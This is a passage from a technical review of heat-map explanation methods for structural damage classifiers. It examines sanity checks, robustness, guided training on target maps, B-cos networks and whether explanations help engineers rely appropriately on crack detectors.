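A good match with the masks does support a more modest use of heat maps, producing rough outlines of damage that nobody has marked pixel by pixel. This saves time, because labelling a photograph as cracked or intact is much quicker than tracing the crack. The map doesn't have to be faithful for this use, as long as the outline is good enough.

One option is to let people correct the outlines. *Model-Assisted Labeling via Explainability for Visual Inspection of Civil Infrastructures* (2022) uses cleaned-up Grad-CAM maps as draft annotations, which annotators then accept, reject or refine. Its classifier is structured like a U-Net, so the maps have the same resolution as the photographs. Rejecting a false outline is much faster than drawing one, and annotators who check every image can also find damage that the classifier missed.

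Another option is to train a segmentation network on the rough outlines, as WP-CrackNet does. The 2025 review *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* describes Grad-CAM and similar techniques as the basis of many such methods. The network can smooth out some of the random errors in its training labels, but it will probably reproduce consistent ones, such as outlines that are all three times too wide.

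Forest and colleagues recommend heat-map outlines mainly for damage and materials that have no public masks. Where related masks exist, they expect a network trained on them to be more accurate. Public masks are plentiful for ordinary cracks in concrete and asphalt, and SAM3 is now another way to avoid making new ones. The case for heat maps is stronger for damage such as efflorescence or corrosion, but the studies that measured the quality of outlines on structures tested them mostly on cracks. An agency that wanted to use heat-map outlines for other damage would have to trace at least a small sample by hand to measure the errors.

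## Whether explanations stay reliable when methods, models or conditions change

Engineers will mostly see heat maps on photographs that no researcher has tested, often from a model retrained since it was tested. Researchers can test whether the maps stay reliable under these conditions by changing the model, the photograph or the explanation method, and by examining the maps produced for wrong answers and unfamiliar images.

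### Randomising the model

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heat map that looks the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers can't show what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising the layers of several image classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

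Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later found a bug that had exaggerated the failure for early layers, but confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer. This failure would be easy to overlook on photographs of cracks, because an edge detector traces cracks too.

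The signs of the attributions from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Something similar happens with the three-pixel crack if the classifier's weights (1, −2, 1) are replaced with the arbitrary numbers (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) and the bias is dropped. With an intact wall as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1, 0) for the trained classifier and (0, −0.4, 0) for the altered one. The two maps look identical if the software discards the sign and rescales them for display. The crack remains visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, which is zero everywhere except at the crack. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021)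 left out this multiplication, and the maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and the SHAP approximations then did respond to random weights.

In the masonry study by Forest and colleagues, Integrated Gradients located cracks better with an undamaged baseline. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the classifier would show how much of that gain depends on what the classifier learned.

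The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained different networks to use different objects. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the object each network was trained to use. A version for damage could put a crack and a shadow in every image and train one network to detect the crack and another to detect the shadow.

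Hu and colleagues compared six methods on loose bolts and included a check with randomised labels. Samsami and Nassar cite the 2018 checks as a warning but report no such test of their bridge-deck maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends these checks from classifiers to networks that draw boxes around objects, as some damage detectors do.

### The dispute over layer-wise relevance propagation

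Sixt and colleagues found that many methods that modify backpropagation, including several LRP rules, lose information about the upper layers. The clearest case is the alpha-beta rule with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, which passes on only positive shares of relevance. In effect, it multiplies the relevance at the output by one non-negative matrix for each layer. They proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns are multiples of one another. The output can then change only the overall scale of the map's values, which rescaling for display removes.

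A small invented network shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cracked" | Relevance for "intact" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

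After three layers, the explanations of opposite answers are almost the same. The rule also produced practically identical maps for a cat and a dog when VGG-16 was tested on a photograph of both. The common setting *α* = 2, *β* = 1 allows negative relevance, but it had the same fault in tests on 200 everyday photographs.

DeepLift and LRP-0 did not have this problem, and Sixt and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients can't have it, because they don't modify the backpropagation. But LRP-0 can be very noisy. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* applied it to a network that recognised digits with 91% accuracy on an uneven grey background, similar to concrete, and the maps were poor. LRP users therefore face a trade-off, because the rules that produce clean maps tend to discard information about the decision.

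Mixing rules helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but not change the detail within them. On a 50-layer ResNet, the mixture did not solve the problem. Seibold and colleagues chose a similarly structured mixture for cracks, although theirs relies mainly on the gamma rule, which approaches the *α* = 1, *β* = 0 rule as *γ* grows. If it behaves the same way, the upper layers determine roughly where the heat lies, and the lower layers produce the thin line that looks like a crack.

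LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They object first that the usual similarity measure favours noisy maps. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. They also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers barely respond to a plain surface, no weights above them can make that surface important, so a faithful map should still give it little relevance. Skip connections preserve even more of the original behaviour. When the developers randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed.

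To test faithfulness, Binder and colleagues also replaced highly ranked regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better on this test than the gradient methods that had scored best on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to check whether a method responds to randomisation at all, not to rank the methods that do.

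That is a convincing case against ranking methods by the check, but it doesn't account for the cat-and-dog result, because Sixt and colleagues left the trained network alone and changed only the class they asked about. Noise can't explain the result either, since it makes maps less similar. The same test would be easy to run on a crack classifier by computing the LRP maps for "cracked" and "intact". A crack should normally count for "cracked" and against "intact", so the signs on it should reverse between the maps. The test has to keep the signs, because exactly opposite maps look identical without them. The test is less suitable for neighbouring damage grades, which may depend on the same pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, warns that related labels can complicate this kind of comparison.

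### What the proofs rule out

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the theory that LRP's developers had cited as a reason to trust it. The theory approximates each layer by a linear formula around a reference point that the user chooses. They proved that if these points stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the result takes much the same form as Input×Gradient. If the points move with the input, a suitable choice of points can justify any map. Support for an LRP map therefore has to come from tests rather than from the theory, although this doesn't make every LRP map wrong.

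Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can also give relevance to an input that the model ignores. For example, suppose one neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, another computes *x*₂, and the output is the first minus the second, which equals *x*₁. If both inputs are 0.5, the output is 0.5. The *α* = 1, *β* = 0 rule assigns all of this to the first neuron and then divides it equally between the inputs, so the irrelevant *x*₂ receives 0.25. LRP-0 gives *x*₂ zero because the contributions from the two paths cancel.

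These proofs apply to particular rules and don't show that every heat map is uninformative. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still describe mixtures of LRP rules as empirically more faithful than any single rule. That is compatible with the proofs, since a mixture can do better on deletion tests while losing some information about the class.

The two sides have moved closer on the randomisation check itself. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, include two of the researchers behind the 2022 reply, and they accept that a good explanation must respond to the model's weights. They repaired the check in two ways. One version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each photograph before comparing them. The gradient methods then did worse, although the gap between the best and worst methods on a small ResNet shrank only from about 0.50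 to 0.46. The other version measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here *e* and *ê* are the maps before and after randomisation, and *ξ* is the entropy of a map's histogram. The entropy is higher when the map's attributions are spread more evenly over the range of values.

All ten methods responded to randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count them as passing the yes-or-no test. But all scored poorly in absolute terms, and no method was consistently best. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The entropy measure also ignores where the heat is, because it uses a histogram of the values. If the heat moved from the crack to a shadow without changing the distribution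 of values, *q* would be zero. The test is therefore very easy to pass, and for cracks it would be more useful to measure how much heat remains on the crack when the network is randomised.

### Harmless changes to the photograph

The opposite requirement is that a map should barely change when nothing important has changed. One common measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the map *φ* by the change *δ* in the photograph and takes the largest ratio among small changes:

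$$L = \max_{\delta}\frac{\lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Suppose a cloud moves and every pixel in the three-pixel example becomes 0.05 brighter. The contrast stays the same, so the class score is still 1.0:

| Map | Original | Brighter photograph | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 1) | (1, −2, 1) | 0 |
| Input×Gradient | (0.90, −0.20, 0.90) | (0.95, −0.30, 0.95) | 1.41 |
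| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0.56, −0.13, 0.56) | (0.59, −0.19, 0.59) | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, intact-wall baseline | (0, 1, 0) | (0.03, 0.94, 0.03) | 0.88 |

The two Integrated Gradients maps are equally stable, although one highlights the crack and the other its surroundings, so an engineer can't tell from stability alone which map is relevant to their question.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared such measures using three dummy maps as controls: random numbers, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image. The blob never moves, so it is perfectly stable even though it contains no information about the model. They also found that methods rank almost identically by the largest change in a map and by the average change, so reporting both adds little.

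A stricter test shifts all pixel values by a constant and adjusts the network to compensate, so that every prediction stays the same. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, the map should not change either. Input×Gradient fails this test, as the earlier example of subtracting a typical brightness showed. Integrated Gradients passes if the user shifts the baseline too.

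It is harder to be sure that a change to a real photograph is harmless. Compressing the file or moving the camera slightly may leave the prediction at "cracked" but lower the class score considerably, and a faithful map may then need to change. Researchers should therefore report the change in score alongside the change in the map. If they shift the photograph sideways, they should shift the map back before comparing it with the original. Class activation maps may still change abruptly, because a crack near the edge of a 32-pixel cell can move into the next one.

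### When several methods agree

If Grad-CAM, LRP and Integrated Gradients all highlight the same crack, it is tempting to treat them as three witnesses. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that each method must first be consistent by itself. Let *z* be a photograph together with the model's output, *X*(*z*) its map, and *d′* and *d* measures of the difference between two cases and between two maps. Their requirements are

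$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)>\delta'$$

Similar cases should get similar maps, and different cases should get different ones. Eigen-CAM violates the second requirement when altering a photograph changes the network's answer but not the map. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, which damage assessment needs because maps for a spalled column and a column with buckled bars may correctly highlight the same place. Researchers should compare methods only after each has met these requirements, and only if the methods share a goal. For example, two Integrated Gradients maps computed from different baselines can disagree without either being wrong.

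Agreement between methods still doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because several methods can give the same wrong one. In the three-pixel crack example, Input×Gradient, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and the exact Shapley formula all give the crack a negative attribution when the baseline is black. A reader who relied on their agreement would wrongly conclude that the crack counted against "cracked". These methods aren't independent. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result that, in a ReLU network without biases, LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLift with a zero baseline are equivalent to Input×Gradient. The Grad-CAM family of methods are also closely related, since they start from the same feature maps.

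Schuster and Boge's argument is purely conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how strongly consistency and agreement correlate with correct explanations. They also leave the tolerances *ε* and *δ* to the user, so a study would have to fix them before looking at the maps. Disagreement is probably more informative than agreement. On Samsami and Nassar's vision transformer, the hottest pixel usually fell on the crack with Score-CAM but rarely with Eigen-CAM. An engineer who saw only one of these maps wouldn't know how much it depended on the choice of method.

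Fresz and colleagues draw a similar distinction from psychological testing, where a test must be consistent to be valid, but a consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Testing the methods on models with planted cues would show whether the methods agree on the right answer.

### Missed cracks and false alarms

Nearly all the maps in damage studies explain correct detections. Samsami and Nassar's three classifiers missed about 35%, 40% and 44% of the cracked deck patches, and the study assessed no maps for the missed patches. Its faithfulness tests used only patches that all three models had recognised, which excluded at least 44% of the cracked patches. The excluded patches presumably had the faintest or most unusual cracks. In the simulated crack-growth sequence, maps were poor when the model was uncertain, so the published results may describe the easiest cases.

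Samsami and Nassar give the reasonable justification that an inspector will want an explanation when the system reports a crack. But by their own figures, 17–25% of the patches that the models classified as cracked were intact, and the study didn't assess maps for these either. An inspector would see such maps routinely. Heat on a joint or a stain could help the inspector dismiss the false alarm, but a neat line of heat along a scratch could make it more convincing.

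An inspector who opens only the flagged patches would never see the map for a missed crack, but that map could help a developer who knows the crack is there. Suppose the crack in the three-pixel example is faint, with brightness 0.65. The sum inside the ReLU is then −0.1, so the class score and its gradient are both zero, and every method that starts from the score gives a blank map. A developer can instead apply Integrated Gradients to the sum before the ReLU. That sum is −0.6 for an intact wall, so with the intact wall as the baseline, the method attributes 0.5 to the crack. The classifier responded to the crack, but slightly too weakly to flag it, and the developer might fix this miss by lowering the threshold.

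In other misses, the network may not have responded to the crack at all. A lower threshold would then mostly add false alarms, and the network needs better training data. Or the network may have treated the crack as a joint, so that it counted as evidence for "intact". Telling these cases apart requires signed maps for both classes, on the same scale as the maps for detected cracks. The usual display rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which can turn a negligible response into a bright patch. Grad-CAM also drops negative values, so a detection and a miss could look identical, as the earlier 2×2 example implies.

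Ordinary deletion tests don't work well on cracks the model missed, because the probability of "cracked" is already low and can't fall much further, whichever pixels are removed. A better test would darken the crack in steps until the model detected it, then check whether the original heat map had highlighted the pixels that raised the score for "cracked" most. Researchers could also use the existing tracings of SDNET2018's deck cracks to compare how much heat falls on missed and detected cracks.

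Maps might even help to find missed cracks, if they looked different on those cracks than on intact concrete. But they would add to the search only if using them found more missed cracks than sorting patches by class probability alone, for the same amount of checking.

### New materials, cameras and earthquakes

On unfamiliar photographs, the model, its explanation or both can fail. Samsami and Nassar take the heat on cracks in DeepCrack images as a sign that the features learned from SDNET2018 transfer reasonably well to other images. But they don't report how many DeepCrack patches the classifiers recognised, and a classifier could produce heat maps that highlight cracks and still miss most of them.

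A useful experiment would change one condition at a time and report accuracy and maps together, with separate results for detected cracks, missed cracks and false alarms. To test the effect of the camera, researchers could photograph the same wall from the same position with two devices. The crack would be in the same place in both photographs, so any large change in the map should come with a change in the class score. If the map changed but the score didn't, the problem would probably be in the explanation.

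A change of material also tests whether a heat map stays faithful when the classifier is wrong. A classifier trained on smooth concrete could easily mistake the mortar joints in masonry for cracks. If it does, a faithful map should highlight the joints, and digitally filling them in should remove the false alarm. A map that highlighted only real cracks would suggest that the explanation was unfaithful, even if it scored well on localisation.

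A new earthquake changes many conditions at once, including the types of building, the debris, the light and how people take photographs. To test the heat maps under these changes, researchers would need to hold back an entire event, including every photograph of the same buildings, and fix the explanation method and its settings beforehand. They could then check whether warning signs in the maps, such as heat on debris instead of the column, were more common when the model was wrong. The uncertainty score that Sezgin and colleagues calculated without a heat map would be an obvious comparison.

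## Training models to attend to chosen regions

In the tests described so far, researchers trained a model first and explained it afterwards. Other researchers use heat maps during training to push the model towards the evidence they want it to use. If this works, it could correct a classifier that relies on shadows. Training this way also makes a good-looking map weaker evidence, because the network is rewarded for producing one.

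### Adding the map to the training objective

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Guided training adds a term for the heat map:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{map}}(\phi, \hat\phi)$$

Here *φ* is the map the network produces, *φ̂* is the target map the researchers chose, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes a mismatch between them. Training requires calculating how each weight affects the map, so the explanation method has to be differentiable, as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are.

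One measure of mismatch is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall scale:

$$L_{\text{map}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\hat\phi_i}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\hat\phi\rVert}$$

Suppose a map has one cell on a crack and one on a shadow, with values (0.6, 0.8), and the target is (1, 0). The similarity is 0.6 and the mismatch is 0.4, so with *λ* = 2 the map adds 0.8 to the loss. Moving all the heat to the crack would remove this 0.8, so the total loss would fall as long as the prediction loss rose by less than 0.8. A larger *λ* allows a larger rise, which can ruin the predictions.

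Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several measures of mismatch between heat maps and target boxes drawn around objects in everyday photographs. One measure pushes the heat to fill the box evenly. Another only rewards a larger share of heat inside the box, and it worked much better when the boxes were too large. This matters for cracks because a diagonal crack two pixels wide fills only about 3% of a box 100 pixels across, so heat spread evenly over the box would mostly cover intact concrete.

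Guided training is meant to change the map by changing what the network uses, but the map can also change without that. Let *s* be the strength of a shadow and *c* the darkness of a crack, both from 0 to 1, and let the class score be

$$S = \min(1,\,5s) + 0.1\,c$$

A cracked wall in full shadow scores 1.1. The shadow term has reached its maximum, so its gradient is zero and the gradient map lies entirely on the crack. The mismatch between the map and a target on the crack is therefore zero. Yet removing the shadow lowers the score to 0.1, while filling the crack lowers it only to 1.0. Saturation can make any model's map misleading by accident, but guided training would reward this network for its misleading map.

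The target can also come from a second network instead of from people. Ma and colleagues, for example, train two networks together on road photographs and push their class activation maps to agree. They want the maps to outline thin cracks, and this training can make those outlines steadier, but both maps can still highlight the same wrong place.

### Crack path or stress field

The most complete experiment on guided training for structural damage was based on an observation by Melching, Strohmann and colleagues (2022) in *Explainable machine learning for precise fatigue crack tip detection*. Like the crack-tip model discussed earlier, their networks find the tip of a fatigue crack from measured surface displacements. *Annotated digital image correlation displacement fields from fatigue crack growth experiments* explains that this is still difficult because of noise, limited resolution and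 the subtle changes in displacement near the tip.

Networks of the same design reached similar accuracy but had very different Grad-CAM maps. Some maps highlighted the crack path behind the tip. Others highlighted the strongly stressed area around and ahead of the tip, but only when the network had a second branch that predicted the tip's coordinates, a design Melching and colleagues call ParallelNets.

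The crack path is a risky cue because the measurements there contain artefacts. For one network that highlighted the path, the estimated crack length jumped by up to 60 mm between successive measurements, although the crack had grown by only about 0.2 mm. When the researchers cropped a measurement so that the path was visible but the tip was not, this network still marked a tip, while a ParallelNets model correctly marked none. This result is good evidence for the maps, since a network that uses the end of the visible path to locate the tip should make this mistake.

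It is less clear that highlighting the stress field made the ParallelNets model more robust. Melching and colleagues compared three selected models in detail, and the best one also had the additional branch, which could have improved both its robustness and its heat map. To test whether the highlighting itself improved robustness, researchers would have to change the maps while keeping the model's design the same.

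### Five training conditions

Talies and colleagues did this with an ordinary U-Net, training ten networks from different random starting points in each of five conditions. Two conditions used targets based on a standard fracture-mechanics formula for the stresses around a crack tip. The binary target was 1 where the stress exceeded 162 megapascals and 0 elsewhere, while the graded target fell from 1 to 0 as the stress dropped from 162 to 75 megapascals. Two others used deliberately misleading targets, one a square in the bottom right corner and the other a pair of patches fading out from the right-hand corners. The fifth condition had no guidance.

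All guided networks first trained for 30 passes through the data without a target, so that their maps had some content to steer, and then for another 370 with *λ* = 2 and maps from Grad-CAM++. In preliminary runs, a large *λ* had made the predictions worse within a few passes, and the networks rarely recovered.

The training data came from the right side of one metal specimen and the validation data from its left side. Talies and colleagues also used two specimens whose crack tips had not been marked. One was thinner than the first specimen but the same width, 160 mm, and the other was 950 mm wide.

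Without marked tips, they could not measure accuracy, so they measured what they call reliability (not the reliability of an explanation), the share of measurements in which the network marks exactly one connected region. Every measurement contains one tip, so marking no region or several is certainly wrong. But marking one region in the wrong place counts as a success, so a network that always marked the centre would get a perfect score.

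| Target for the map | Validation loss | Reliability, thinner specimen | Reliability, large specimen | Deletion area before guidance | Deletion area after guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binary stress field | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Graded stress field | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
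| None | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The validation loss is 1 minus the F1 overlap between the predicted and marked tip. The losses look high partly because the marks are tiny. The networks trained on squares of 5 by 5 pixels around the tip, but the validation marks were 3 by 3 pixels, so even a network that perfectly predicted the larger squares would have a loss of 0.47. The stress targets gave a lower loss, 0.67 against 0.72. This difference is statistically clear but hard to convert into millimetres.

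These losses also describe each network's peak performance. The validation loss fluctuated a lot, so Talies and colleagues kept the weights from the pass where it was lowest. They acknowledge that this makes the results a biased estimate of performance in use, but argue that the comparison is fair because every condition had the same advantage. That is mostly right, although a condition whose loss fluctuates more would gain more from this selection.

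The improvement may come from extra information about the crack tip's position rather than from the physics. Talies and colleagues constructed the stress targets from the marked crack tips and a stress pattern taken from one representative case. Each target therefore gives the network the tip's position a second time, as a region much larger than the small square it is learning to mark. The corner targets do not give the tip's position. A sixth condition, with a plain round patch centred on the tip, would show whether the shape of the stress field matters.

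On the large specimen, reliability was 0.94 with the binary target, 0.86 without guidance and 0.67 with the graded target. Talies and colleagues conclude that physical guidance markedly improved robustness, but networks trained with the two stress targets averaged about 0.8, less than the unguided networks. They chose the binary target for further statistical tests because it had performed best, which makes its advantage look somewhat more certain than it is. The poor result for the graded target is hard to explain. Its networks had the same low validation loss as those with the binary target and slightly better deletion areas, so neither measure indicated that many of them would do badly on a larger specimen.

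### Maps steered into the corners

The networks with misleading targets had validation losses of 0.70 and 0.72, no worse than the 0.72 without guidance. Their maps moved towards the corners, but matched their targets less closely than the maps in the stress conditions did. Training can therefore move a map to a region no engineer would choose without reducing accuracy. It could presumably also move a map onto the damage while the network still based its predictions on something else, so a convincing map from a guided network is, by itself, weak evidence of how the network works.

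However, Talies and colleagues suggest that the corners still contain some of the displacement caused by the crack, without the artefacts found along its path. The guided networks may therefore have come to rely partly on the corners.

The deletion test, which here adds noise to the highlighted pixels, can help check this. The deletion area (lower is better) fell in both stress conditions, but it rose from 0.47 to 0.59 when the target was one corner and from 0.52 to 0.55 when it was two. The test detected a loss of faithfulness that the validation loss did not show, which is a good reason to report such a test whenever training has shaped the maps.

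It is less certain that the misleading guidance caused the loss. The unguided networks have a deletion area of 0.60 both before and after the later training, with the same standard deviation and confidence interval, which would be surprising if Talies and colleagues had measured them twice. The other four groups, trained in the same way until guidance began, averaged 0.49 at that point. If 0.60 is really the value at the end of ordinary training, the maps become less faithful even without guidance, and the corner targets did no additional harm. Talies and colleagues instead attribute the different starting values to chance and the later changes to the guidance.

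The improvement with the stress targets may also have another explanation. Noise near the crack tip is likely to disturb any network's outline of the tip, so a map that covers the tip should do well on the test whatever the network has learned. Researchers could check this by using the stress target to choose which pixels to alter for the unguided networks. If the stress target's deletion area were also about 0.35, guidance might have improved only the maps.

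### Changing the map or changing the images

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested more directly whether guidance changes what a network relies on. They pasted pictures of clothes onto everyday backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They planted a shortcut that matched the garment in up to 95% of the training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the main test, the shortcut was paired with garments at random, so a network that relied on it would make more mistakes.

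Some of the networks were trained with a target for their maps, as in the crack-tip experiment, and others on altered images, for instance with everything except the garment removed. The map targets increased agreement between the maps and the garments' outlines by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Altered images increased accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These modest gains are slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each *λ* for its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts.

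Higher accuracy and better-looking maps did not reliably come with more faithful maps. Removing the background worked best for the corner squares and strong background cues, and less well for the tint, which also covered the garment. A collection in which the photographs of cracks are slightly darker overall would have the same problem.

When a suspected shortcut is easy to edit, altering the training images seems the better first step for damage models. Developers could add shadows to photographs of both cracked and intact walls, or paste buildings from satellite images into random neighbourhoods, as Guo and colleagues did to test finished models. Pasting a cut-out crack onto other photographs of intact concrete would be more suitable than placing it on a blank background, because it keeps the contrast between the crack and the wall.

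### Predicting where inspectors look

*Inspector gaze-guided multitask learning for explainable structural damage assessment* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XIDLE-Net, a network whose target maps come from inspectors' eye movements. The network predicts both a damage level and a map of where inspectors would look, and is trained on damage labels and recorded gaze together. The photographs and damage labels come from PEER Hub ImageNet. A Swin Transformer extracts features from each photograph, and a convolutional part of the network helps turn them into a map.

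XIDLE-Net classified 78.1% of the photographs correctly, and its maps were 39.7% better at predicting gaze than Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement in explainability, but XIDLE-Net was trained on gaze data and the ResNet-50 was not, so an advantage is unsurprising. Grad-CAM is also meant to show what a model relies on, not where inspectors look. If the ResNet-50 relied on something that inspectors ignore, a faithful Grad-CAM map would predict their gaze badly.

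A more basic problem is that a predicted gaze map may not explain the classification. If the shared features include one for cracks and one for shadows, the damage output could use only the shadow feature while the gaze output uses only the crack feature. The map could then match the inspectors' gaze perfectly without showing why the network chose a damage level.

In the guided training of Talies and colleagues, by contrast, Grad-CAM++ computes the map from the same output that the network uses to mark the crack tip. In a network with two outputs, the final layers for the damage level are usually separate from those for the map. If that is true of XIDLE-Net, replacing the weights of its damage layers with random numbers would change its answers but leave every gaze map unchanged, so the maps would fail the randomisation check.

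Training on gaze could still improve classification indirectly, by leading the shared part of the network to extract features from the places inspectors examine. Researchers could test this by training the same network with and without the gaze data and comparing its accuracy on photographs from other earthquakes. They could also replace the regions of highest predicted gaze with images of intact concrete and record how often the predicted damage level changes. Zhang and colleagues have published the trained weights and the gaze data, so other researchers could run the second test.

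Gaze is also an imperfect training target. An inspector may look at a stain for several seconds to make sure it isn't a crack, and the recording would mark the stain as important. A predicted gaze map might still help direct an inexperienced inspector to the right part of a photograph, but its value for that purpose does not depend on how the network graded the damage.

### Explanations built into the network

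B-cos networks, which Forest and colleagues included in their masonry study, need neither a target map nor a separate explanation method. A B-cos neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs *x*, as an ordinary neuron does, but it first scales its weights *w* to length 1, written *ŵ*. It then multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights:

$$z = \lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1}\;\hat w^\top x$$

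With *B* = 2, the setting that Forest and colleagues used, the neuron responds strongly only if the input closely resembles the pattern in its weights. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. For any one photograph, the cosine is just a number, so each neuron computes a weighted sum. All the layers together then reduce to a single set of weights *W*(*x*) for that photograph, and the contribution of pixel *i* to the class score is

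$$A_i = W_i(x)\,x_i$$

The contributions add up to the score, apart from any fixed constant, and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline or propagation rule. Input×Gradient contributions also add up exactly to the score in a ReLU network without biases. But nothing in an ordinary network encourages the weights to resemble the image, so its maps are often harder to read.

Under this guarantee, the map accounts exactly for the calculation on a given photograph, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the crack were absent. B-cos networks usually store each pixel's darkness alongside its brightness, so black isn't encoded as zero. For the three-pixel crack, a neuron with equal weights for a bright left pixel, a dark middle pixel and a bright right pixel outputs 1.55, and each pixel contributes 0.52. Brightening the crack to match the wall lowers the output by 0.78, more than the crack's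 contribution, because it also changes the cosine and therefore the weights on the other two pixels.

On the masonry walls, the B-cos network, whose explanations are faithful by construction, was much less accurate than the ordinary VGG-11. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cracked and on intact patches) was 74.1%, against 89.0% for VGG-11, and it missed more than twice as many cracks. For an inspector, an exact explanation of the cracks it detected would hardly make up for the additional ones it missed.

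The loss of accuracy may not be inherent in the B-cos design. Forest and colleagues report that the B-cos network recognised only 61% of the cracked patches it had trained on, while the ordinary network recognised all of them. The B-cos network had therefore learned its training data poorly, perhaps because it started from random weights and had only 767 patches to learn from. In their developers' tests, B-cos networks lost only a little accuracy on a standard set of everyday pictures. Rao and colleagues started from networks already trained on a large collection of photographs, and their guided B-cos models classified better than their guided ordinary ones. Nobody has shown whether starting from pretrained networks would also close the gap on cracks.

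B-cos networks may also suit guided training better, because the target then applies to the contributions that make up the score. The network could still use a shortcut that the map doesn't show, for example by giving the crack a large weight only when a shadow is present, but the map would now show the saturated shadow from the earlier formula.

Rao and colleagues tried this on composite photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. They drew boxes around the birds in only 1% of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 43% to 56%, a real change in behaviour but still little better than guessing between two classes. Researchers could run the same experiment with cracks by training a network on photographs of shaded cracked walls and sunlit intact ones, marking the cracks in a few of them,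 and counting how many cracks the guided network misses in full sun.

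## Whether explanations help engineers decide

An engineer may like a heat map, trust the model more because of it, or make better decisions with it. Each can happen without the others, though studies often treat them as one outcome. For example, the engineer who rated overlays for Samsami and Nassar judged how well each map captured the crack but made no decisions with the maps.

### Appropriate reliance

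Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is closely related to trust calibration, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the balance between people's trust and the actual trustworthiness of the system. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, a questionnaire about trust can't show whether people rely on a model appropriately. A common failure is automation bias, which *Integrating Evidence into the Design of XAI and AI-based Decision Support Systems* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes as trusting an automated tool so much that people ignore or undervalue their own judgement.

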